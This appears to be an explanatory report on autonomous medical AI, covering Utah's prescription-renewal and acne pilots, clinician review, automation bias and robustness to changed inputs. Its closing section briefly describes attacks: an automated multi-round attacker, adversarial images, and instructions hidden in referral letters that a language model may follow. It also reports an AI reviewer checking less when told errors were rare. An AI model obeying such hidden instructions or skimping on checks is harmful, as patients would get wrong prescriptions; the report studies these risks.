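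Stage 1 is an assisted service, and stages 2 and 3 are fully automated. Accounts of Doctronic's stage 2 differ. The table follows the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes checks on only 10% of cases.

Doctronic is still in the first stage. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a doctor still had to approve each renewal. The agreement's first term ended that month, and the state has to decide whether to extend it.

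### What the Utah results show

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI and the clinicians agreed on the treatment plan 99.2% of the time. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, so the study gave limited evidence about renewing prescriptions for long-term drugs, the task Doctronic was asking to automate.

Fierce Healthcare summarises more direct evidence from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor thought renewal was appropriate for 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI passed the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors called 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

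Out of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed 72. One doctor questioned six or seven of those renewals, and both doctors questioned about two, which would have gone to the pharmacy without review. About nine other patients waited for a doctor unnecessarily.

The 97% figure favors the AI because second doctors saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so their opinions could only raise the approval rate. If they had also reviewed the renewals the first doctor approved, they would probably have questioned some. In *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, the State of Utah says that the reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. That is encouraging, but it also means that errors are hard to count, because doctors themselves disagree about the right answer.

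None of the disagreements seems to have been serious. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, mentions no serious safety incidents and rates the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Doctronic supplied the risk analyses and its own doctors did the reviews, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

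The sample was small, and the threshold for advancing is also low. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says it now needs 250 in each group of drugs, and the state's approval. The change makes sense, because a good record with allergy tablets is little evidence about heart drugs. But by the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error show only that such errors are rarer than about one in 83. The hypothetical clinic needed them to be rarer than one in 6,000 to justify dropping review.

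The reviewing doctors also judge each renewal on the information that the AI has gathered, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. If the AI doesn't collect an important fact, the doctor may not see it either, and the two will agree. A pharmacist quoted in Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but the AI can't. Similarly, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician then has to work out whether the drug caused it.

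In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) raised the same concern when it asked the state to suspend the pilot, warning that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal, but it did consider the problem of missing information. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, and the slides for the board list better record requirements among the improvements.

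### From renewals to first prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will plan exercises for women with pelvic floor problems. The third pilot, Nolla's acne app, goes further than Doctronic's because it can choose a drug that no clinician has prescribed to the patient before. The patient photographs their face from five angles and answers questions about their health. The app then scores the acne and picks one of eight creams and gels.

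The state has limited the possible harm by restricting which drugs the app can prescribe. Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The app must stop and call in a doctor for anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

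To move to the next stage, Nolla must match the doctors' decisions in at least 95% of cases and miss none of these "hard stops", according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The value of the no-miss requirement depends on how many patients should trigger a hard stop. If ten of the first 100 patients should trigger one and the app catches all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Nolla could get better evidence by testing the app on several hundred invented patients who should all trigger one.

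### General medical AI on prepared cases

These services seem modest compared with how well general medical AI performs on tests. In a 2026 study in *Nature*, an AI system called MIRA gave the right diagnosis in 87.8% of 311 simulated cases, compared with 78.1% for physicians. The AI got about 38 cases wrong, and the physicians about 68. A patient might reasonably ask why physicians should make the final decision if they were less accurate in this study.

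Simulated cases differ from real consultations partly because their writers have already chosen and supplied the facts that matter, while real patients don't know which facts those are. In a randomised study that Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, 1,298 members of the public read descriptions of medical problems and decided what to do. Language models given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models identified one in at most about a third of cases, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. They often left out details that the model needed or overlooked the right suggestion in its answer. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a test without patients can't show whether they do.

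Rare emergencies are a different problem because a test may not include any. Suppose a dangerous drug reaction affects one patient in 10,000. Even if the 311 cases were a random sample of real patients, there would be a 97% chance that none of them had it. A system that always missed the reaction could therefore lose no points for it. Test writers can add emergencies deliberately, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did when they tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, in early 2026. The service recognised textbook emergencies such as a stroke, but its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. In some cases, it told patients with a life-threatening complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two.

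A correct diagnosis can also come with harmful advice. *First, Do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. In about 22% of cases, the worst models made recommendations that could cause severe harm. Roughly three quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to order a needed test. The best models did better than generalist doctors, so the study doesn't count against using them. But patients can't easily notice an omission, because nothing in the answer looks wrong.

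The eye-screening trial shows how much can change between a prepared test and a clinic, even for a task as narrow as reading four photographs. A general system can encounter far more situations that its testers left out.

### Why deployed agents have so little freedom

For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025 about how much autonomy AI agents really have in health care. One interviewee put that autonomy at "0%", and almost all said that current systems need continuing human oversight.

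Clinics have used autonomous eye screening for years, so the researchers' conclusion that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical settings is wrong as a general statement. The interviewees mostly had newer agents and language models in mind, and their account of those fits what has happened in Utah. The researchers interviewed twenty people, some of whom they found through other interviewees. These people can explain why hospitals hold back, but their answers can't show how common each reason is.

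One of their reasons was inconsistency. When a professor of medicine asked a multi-agent system which clinical trials a particular patient could join, it sometimes listed four and sometimes none. The founder of a health-care AI company said that clinicians want a system that always behaves the same way, and that he did not know how to get past the limit that occasional errors impose. Another interviewee said that surgeons are "on the hook" for the result whatever the software recommended.

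The work is also harder to hand over than it looks. Ordering a wheelchair involves filling in a form, checking the insurance, finding a chair and planning the patient's discharge with several other people. An agent that only completes the form leaves most of the job undone, and nobody is sure how to test an agent that does the whole job. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite a review in which 83% of evaluations of AI agents measured technical correctness, while only 5% covered behaviour over time. They also cite research on medical systems in which agents that rarely invented facts when working alone did so at rates of up to about 14% when working in a chain, because an early error left later agents to fill the gaps.

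Agents have done best with notes, billing and insurance approvals, where mistakes are usually less dangerous. In clinical work, they save time but still work under supervision. One assistant cut the time needed to program a patient's brain stimulator from fifteen minutes to five, but a clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect. An interviewee suggested that the acceptable error rate depends on whether there is time to correct a mistake. There usually is time in primary care, where the patient comes back, but often not in an emergency room.

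Prescribers make a similar distinction. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US clinicians, and 23.5% supported letting AI renew low-risk drugs without sign-off for patients with no complex conditions. Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions and for renewals of high-risk drugs.

### What the authorised services have in common

The services that already run without case-by-case approval each do one narrow job. Eye screening checks for one disease, ChestLink can issue only one kind of report, and UpDoc changes one number. Because these systems have so few possible outputs, developers can list most of the ways each could be wrong. Doctronic's AI also has a short list of outputs, but any part of a patient's health could provide a reason to refuse a renewal.

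Regulators also know what kind of patient the system will be used on. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for the kind of patient in its trial, and the manufacturer ran another study when the camera changed. A chatbot open to the public is not limited to a defined group of patients.

Being able to check the result also helps. A reading centre can grade a retina, and a blood test shows whether an insulin dose is working. For a prescription renewal, the nearest equivalent so far is another doctor's opinion, which is why Utah measures agreement with doctors. A better check would follow the patients and count how many the drug harmed, but that takes longer and needs many more patients.

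Finally, each service has a way to decline cases or a limit it can't exceed. ChestLink, for example, left more than 90% of the Danish X-rays to radiologists. An AI system may therefore be fully autonomous in the cases it handles and still save little work.

The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) has launched Advocate, a programme to build AI agents for a much broader task, managing cardiovascular disease, according to Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle in Fierce Healthcare. Advocate is a development programme, so its agents would still need authorisation before treating patients alone. Managing heart disease involves several drugs, repeated tests and occasional emergencies, so the agents would face most of the obstacles below at once.

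| Obstacle | Example | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes from run to run | Four suitable trials for a patient, then none | Reliability |
| Too few cases to show that serious errors are rare | 250 renewals in a drug group | Reliability |
| The equipment changes | A handheld retinal camera | Robustness |
| Patients leave out what matters | Members of the public consulting a language model | Robustness |
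| The system never collects a relevant fact | Blood pressure before a lisinopril renewal | Safety |
| The danger lies outside the task | Signs of glaucoma during diabetic eye screening | Safety |
| An emergency does not look like one | Complications of diabetes in the ChatGPT Health test | Safety and robustness |

More testing would help mainly with the reliability problems. Even after 18,000 renewals in each drug group, Doctronic's AI would not have a recent blood pressure reading for any patient on lisinopril unless somebody had designed it to request one.

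## Does review by a clinician make up for AI errors?

The calculations for the prescription service assumed, for illustration, that a reviewing doctor catches 60% of the system's serious errors. Utah still has a doctor approve every renewal, and hospitals keep clinicians in charge of most AI tools, because they expect human review to turn an unreliable system into a safe service. Review achieves this only if the reviewer notices the errors, has time to act on them, and makes different mistakes from the machine.

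The reviewer also has to leave correct decisions alone. If the system is wrong in a share p of cases, the reviewer corrects a share d of those errors, and the reviewer wrongly changes a share f of the correct decisions, the error rate after review is

p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × f

Review reduces the number of errors only if p × d is larger than (1 − p) × f, where p is the system's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the doctor catches, and f is the share of its correct decisions that the doctor spoils. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases and the doctor catches 60% of the errors, the doctor can spoil about 3% of the correct decisions before review adds more errors than it removes. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the doctor catches the same share, the limit is about one correct decision in 1,700. A clinic could tolerate more than that, since a needless refusal usually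 does less harm than a dangerous renewal. But false alarms are common. In Utah's pilot, a second doctor supported about two thirds of the renewals that the first had questioned.

### Does the clinician improve on the AI?

An analysis of 52 studies found that clinicians using AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. Fewer than half of the teams did better than both the clinician and the AI working separately. The seven-point gain shows that AI helps clinicians, but a clinic thinking of removing review needs to know whether the clinician helps the AI.

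Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the same experiments and attributes this result to designs that paid too little attention to how people learn. This is a fair objection, because a doctor who has used a system for a year may know where it tends to go wrong, unlike a volunteer in a one-hour experiment.

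The gap between the AI alone and clinicians using it was especially wide in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In this trial, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, and half of the physicians had access to the language model GPT-4. Physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Several of the same researchers then built a version of GPT-4 that set out where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested this version on 70 clinicians, who scored 82% to 85% with it and 75% without it. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the clinicians who used it.

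Better design helped the clinicians a good deal, but there was still no sign that they improved on the AI. However, the clinicians worked from written cases, so they could not notice that a patient looked ill or was leaving something out.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

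*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the field, reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Higher detection would be less reassuring if screening were missing other cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which are missed at screening and found before the next round or within two years of the last one.

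There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. The difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate up to 20% more. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms among healthy women. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

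MASAI shows that AI can take over much of the second radiologist's work, but not that a programme could do without the first, since at least one radiologist read every image. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gives some idea of what that radiologist contributes. On past mammograms, the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. If nobody had read the images with lower scores, about one in eight of those cancers would have been missed. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5%, which would halve the number missed.

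### Primary care in Kenya

In Kenya, researchers tested the opposite arrangement, in which the AI checks the clinician. Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed largely by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. Its AI Consult tool, built on the language model GPT-4o, checks the record as the officer fills it in and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of about 40,000 visits, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but the study was not randomised.

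Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran that trial in 2025 with 103 officers and 9,691 patients at 16 clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Experts who read 2,000 of the records judged the diagnoses and treatment plans clearly better in the AI group. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the AI group had an estimated five or so fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Few patients in either group had a treatment failure, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Most people with a fever or a cough also recover even if the recorded diagnosis or treatment plan is poor.

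A clinician with the final say can block a system's good decisions as well as its bad ones. In the trial, experts examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged its advice mostly or definitely sound in 918. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's response was not justified in 716 cases. The officers may have known things about the patients that were not in the record, but this is unlikely to explain most of those cases.

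### When the AI gives wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Researchers measure it by planting errors in that output. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

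| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the closest we have to a measured value of d, the share of errors that a reviewer corrects. It is well below 60%, even for the most experienced group. The exact figures probably don't carry over to a clinic, because errors were far more frequent in the experiment than in real products and no patient depended on the answer.

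An AI system can also mislead clinicians when it fails to flag a problem. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The readers repeated more of the AI's mistakes when they could see its output.

Language models have a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. That half scored 14 percentage points lower than the other.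 If the whole effect came from the three altered cases, the loss on those was about 28 points.

Some evidence suggests that review by experienced clinicians can make up for AI errors. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation, while medical students were more likely to defer to the advice. Experience also helped in the mammogram experiment, though much less. It may have helped less there because a radiologist who is unsure about a faint shadow has little besides the AI's advice to rely on, while an experienced doctor can check a familiar diagnosis against what they know.

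Warnings can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, again with errors in three cases out of six. One group saw a general accuracy figure for ChatGPT and a traffic light for each recommendation, with the colour based on the average rating from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other. Such warnings work only as long as the other models don't share ChatGPT's mistakes.

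### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A better AI system makes fewer errors, but the reviewer may also miss a larger share of those that remain, because in nearly every case they review, the system is right. If the prescription service is wrong once in 1,000 requests, a doctor who reviews 40 a day will come across an error about every 25 working days. If it is wrong once in 10,000, that falls to about one error a year.

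Psychologists have studied this problem in people who search images for rare targets. In a simulated baggage check, people missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of bags had one as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* reports that professional mammogram readers also missed cancers when 1% of cases had one, but found the same cancers when half the cases did. The 1% condition was part of what seemed to be their normal work, while the 50% condition was obviously an experiment, so if anything they should have tried harder when cancers were rare.

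The effect may be larger or smaller for prescription records, because reading a record is different from searching an image. A small study of programming suggests a similar effect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that produced no visible error. Right after the agent had visibly failed, they resolved 12 of 24 such defects. When the agent had completed one task correctly since the failure, they resolved 1 of 11. People who missed a defect were often highly confident in the result.

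Weak incentives and limited time also make review less reliable. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that even motivated reviewers have limited capacity. If AI triples the number of applications an agency must review, and better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by half. Careful checking can also use up the time the AI was supposed to save, as Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* points out.

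Whether review is worth its cost can depend on its catch rate. In the earlier example, a $5 review that caught 60% of serious errors prevented $6 of loss. At the inexperienced radiologists' 20% catch rate, it would prevent only $2. If the system made one serious error in 1,000 requests instead of one in 5,000, review with the same 20% catch rate would prevent $10 of loss, which is more than it costs. But four out of five serious errors would still reach the patient, so the service can still be unsafe even when review saves money.

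### Loss of skill

A reviewer also needs to be able to do the task without the AI. The main evidence that this ability can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen helps doctors find adenomas while it is on. In a trial with 685 patients, it raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, according to Sánchez.

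Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before four Polish centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a relative drop of about a fifth.

Sánchez treats this as an early signal, because the study was not randomised and the patients or the season could explain part of the drop. Sánchez's search found no other study that measured loss of skill directly. If the effect is real, it matters most for services that rely on a clinician as the backup. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) describes how pathologists who examine bone marrow could see fewer cells as AI takes over routine samples, and so become less able to tell when it is wrong.

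### Other ways to divide the work

An alternative is for the clinician to review only the doubtful cases and leave the rest to the AI. Suppose the prescription service makes 10 errors in 10,000 requests. A doctor who reviews every request and catches 60% of the errors will stop six. If the system could flag 500 doubtful requests that contained eight of the errors, a doctor who reviewed only those could also stop six, while checking a twentieth as many requests. Errors would be 16 times as common among the requests the doctor saw, which should make them easier to notice. The difficulty is choosing the 500, which depends on how well the system can identify the requests it is likely to get wrong.

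MASAI is the best evidence for this approach, although it reduced the number of readers for most images rather than removing them. Prescribers seem to want something similar. In the survey by LaRocco and colleagues, a majority would not permit autonomous prescribing unless the system handed over cases when its confidence was low. If the system was unsure because it had seen too few similar patients, respondents leaned towards having it give no recommendation. Withholding the recommendation would also protect against automation bias, since the doctor would have no answer to copy.

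Another option is for the clinician to decide before seeing the AI's answer. Everett and colleagues compared this with showing the AI's answer first and found no significant difference in overall scores. Clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which may be because the AI was usually right. The researchers had not planted errors in the AI's advice, so the trial can't show whether deciding first protects a clinician from bad advice.

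When clinicians went first, the AI saw their answers, and in 48% of a sample of cases its own list included all three of their diagnoses. When the AI went first, this happened in 3%. This was a flaw in the procedure, because a second opinion is worth less if it repeats the first. A clinic should therefore keep the doctor's answer from the AI as well. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of breast screening, did something close to this. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading, but it saves no reading time because the radiologists still do all their usual work.

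analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* explains why independent answers are valuable. Humans and AI make systematically different errors, so each can make up for some of the other's. That study also used only written cases.

A clinic could instead let the AI's decisions take effect and audit a random sample. Suppose it checks 500 renewals a month, about 12% of the total, and the auditor recognises every error. If a fault pushes the error rate up to 1%, the audit has a 99% chance of finding at least one error that month. If the rate is one in 6,000, the chance is 8%. Audits like this are therefore likely to detect a fault that causes frequent errors but likely to miss rare ones, and they come too late for the patients already affected.

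Checking a model against many patients' records can reveal problems that case-by-case review misses. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false, as Sánchez recounts. Clinicians had been seeing the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have worked out these rates from their own experience.

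Planting known errors among real cases might keep reviewers alert. Airports already insert fake threats into baggage images. Such methods have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback was the only one that worked, and it also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

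A second AI could also do the reviewing, since it doesn't get tired. But in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model that reviewed drafts about company accounts also checked less when told that errors were rare. It usually checked everything or nothing, and switched near the point where checking was no longer worth the cost stated in its instructions.

### The case for keeping review

One reason a clinic may want to keep a reviewer who rarely changes a decision is that the few changes may matter a great deal. A doctor who stops one fatal prescription in 100,000 will appear to contribute little in any monthly report. But at $5 per review, preventing that death cost $500,000, which many health systems would consider money well spent. This argument depends on the doctor catching that one case, and the evidence on rare errors gives some reason to doubt that.

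Gitau defends review on grounds of accountability. Under the World Health Organization's principles for AI in health, final decisions should remain with humans, and Gitau wants the clinician to have both the authority to decide and responsibility for the result. LaRocco and colleagues warn that clinicians who sign off on decisions they can't check take on responsibility without providing real oversight. Gitau accepts that time pressure can have this effect, and proposes interfaces that show the AI's confidence and make it easy to disagree, as well as a commitment to keep pathologists in practice.

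Clinicians' need for practice is a reason to keep some review. If they stop doing a task, the clinic may have nobody who can take over when the system fails or judge whether a new version is any good. Instead of approving every case, doctors could handle a random share of requests from start to finish without AI. This would maintain their skills and give the clinic a baseline for evaluating the system.

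A clinician who sees the patient can also learn facts that the AI never collects, but an appointment costs much more than $5. In the prescription service, a doctor who sees only the AI's summary and an "approve" button has little to add. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) objects to tools that hand doctors a finished conclusion, and argues that AI should support the doctor's own reasoning.

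## How can AI be made to withstand changed or hostile inputs?

Reviewers miss many errors, so a service depends on how well the AI system handles changed inputs. Some changes come from ordinary events, such as a clinic buying new record software or starting to treat older patients. Others are deliberate attempts to make the system err. Researchers can train systems to withstand certain changes and can sometimes prove that they do. But most of the proofs cover small numerical changes to an input, which are usually not the kind that cause trouble in a clinic.

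### Why accuracy falls in a new setting

Distribution shift does the most damage when a system relies on a shortcut that works only in its training data, such as looking for the template of the doctor who saw the frailest patients in the earlier example. Suppose, with invented figures, that the prescription service learned from 1,000 requests, of which the 200 from frail patients should have been refused and the other 800 granted. The system could learn to refuse every request that uses the doctor's template, or it could learn to judge the medical facts with 96% accuracy.

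| Requests | Number | Accuracy of the template rule | Accuracy of the medical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail patients, doctor's template | 190 | 100% | 96% |
| Frail patients, ordinary template | 10 | 0% | 96% |
| Other patients, ordinary template | 790 | 100% | 96% |
| Other patients, doctor's template | 10 | 0% | 96% |
| All | 1,000 | 98% | 96% |

An algorithm that maximises average accuracy will choose the template rule. When the doctor retires and all her patients move to the ordinary template, that rule grants every request, including the 200 from frail patients. Its accuracy drops to 80%, while the medical rule's stays at 96%.

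Hospital data contain many such shortcuts. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that hospitals rarely collect data for machine learning, so their records and images carry traces of local equipment, coding habits and ways of working. A larger data set can still contain these traces, and a larger model may exploit them more efficiently.

If developers can guess the shortcut, they can change the training data so that it no longer works, for instance by adding more frail patients on the ordinary template. If they can't, they have to search for it with tools that show which features or training examples led to a prediction. The National Academies compare these tools to software debuggers and note that using them takes a lot of human work. Other methods aim to learn only causal relationships, but they often need controlled experiments that are hard to run where mistakes are dangerous.

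*Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model that sorts patients' online messages into eight kinds of request. The researchers trained it on messages to a single hospital, then ran it unchanged on 497 messages from Haodf, a national platform with more first-time consultations. The model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false classifications, fell from 0.68 to 0.58.

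Two language models not trained on the hospital's messages fell even further, from about 0.59 to 0.39. They could not have learned shortcuts from that hospital, so the Haodf messages were probably harder to classify in general, which may also explain some of the trained model's drop. A drop in accuracy at a new site therefore shows that there is a problem, but not whether a shortcut caused it.

Without a local test, a hospital may not notice the drop, just as clinicians using the sepsis warning model could not tell how many cases it missed.

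### Stress tests of medical language models

In a stress test, researchers alter an input and check whether the answer changes when, and only when, it should. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians considered impossible to answer without the medical image. GPT-5 got 66% right with the image and 38% without it, while guessing would give 20%.

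The researchers then replaced the four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, and GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%. This suggests that its earlier advantage came from patterns in the answer options. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3% without the image because it usually refused to answer, which a clinic would prefer to a guess.

GPT-5 did not always use the image well when it had one. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues swapped the image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, though some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. *MedEinst* (2026) found a larger drop in diagnostic accuracy. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly diagnosed about 54% of ordinary cases, compared with 10 to 15% of cases that looked familiar but contained a less obvious piece of evidence for another disease.

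The tone of a message can affect the medical advice a language model gives. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked physicians and five language models whether patients could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On the original patient descriptions, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate (91.7%) than the physicians (90.5%). When the researchers rewrote the descriptions in more colourful language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points.

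A rewrite can accidentally change the medical content, so the researchers also analysed separately the cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. Averaged over four kinds of rewrite, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on these cases and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, while the physicians gained 0.8. Selecting cases this way favours the physicians, but the models' losses still matter because most physicians saw no reason to change the advice.

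Other people's opinions can also mislead a model. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, found that the odds of a shift in the model's advice on borderline cases were about 12 times as high (plausible range 4 to 37) when family or friends played down the symptoms. Most shifts were towards less urgent care.

In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested cases in which the patient contradicted the evidence. In one, a patient firmly denied drinking although blood tests pointed to alcohol-related liver damage, and GPT-5 dropped the correct diagnosis. In this part of the study, GPT-5 reversed 27% of its correct assessments and DeepSeek reversed 6%. There were only 40 cases, so the exact rates are uncertain.

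However, a low reversal rate is not always a good sign. A compressed version of the Qwen model reversed only 5% of its correct assessments, but it extracted very little of the relevant information from cluttered patient accounts. Training on medical text did not help a small Qwen model, which reversed 27% of its correct assessments before the training and 50% after it.

GPT-5 dates from 2025, and later models may handle these cases better. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) tested several 2026 models by adding false medical statements to questions. One type of false statement misled GPT-5.4 in 39.6% of attempts with no extra reasoning and in 36.1% with a medium amount. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning raised the rate slightly, from 61.7% to 65.0%, even though its accuracy on unaltered questions stayed at about 83%. Developers therefore can't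 assume that longer reasoning makes a model harder to mislead.

### Accidents and attacks

A system can cope well with accidental changes to its inputs and still be easy to attack, because an attacker deliberately looks for its weaknesses. Suppose that 1% of the ways to phrase a request cause the prescription service to issue a drug it should refuse. Patients who phrase their requests naturally would trigger the fault about 1% of the time. Someone who wanted the drug and tried 300 phrasings would have a 95% chance of finding one that worked (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

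Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, tested models with an automated attacker that adjusted its approach after each reply, for up to five rounds. On medical exam questions that the models had first answered correctly, the attacker produced a wrong answer 94% of the time. The most resistant model, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69%. These figures measure what a persistent opponent could achieve, not error rates for ordinary patients. Some of the alterations also made the questions harder.

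An attacker can calculate a change to an image that is too slight for a person to notice but makes the system label it differently. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. An attacker can also hide instructions in a document that a language model has to read, such as a referral letter. The model may follow them because it receives its own instructions and the document as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between the two.

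Defences against attacks do not always help with accidents. Alur and colleagues observe that image defences often assume an attacker who makes small numerical changes to the pixels, whereas real disturbances come from rain, fog or physical alterations to the scene.

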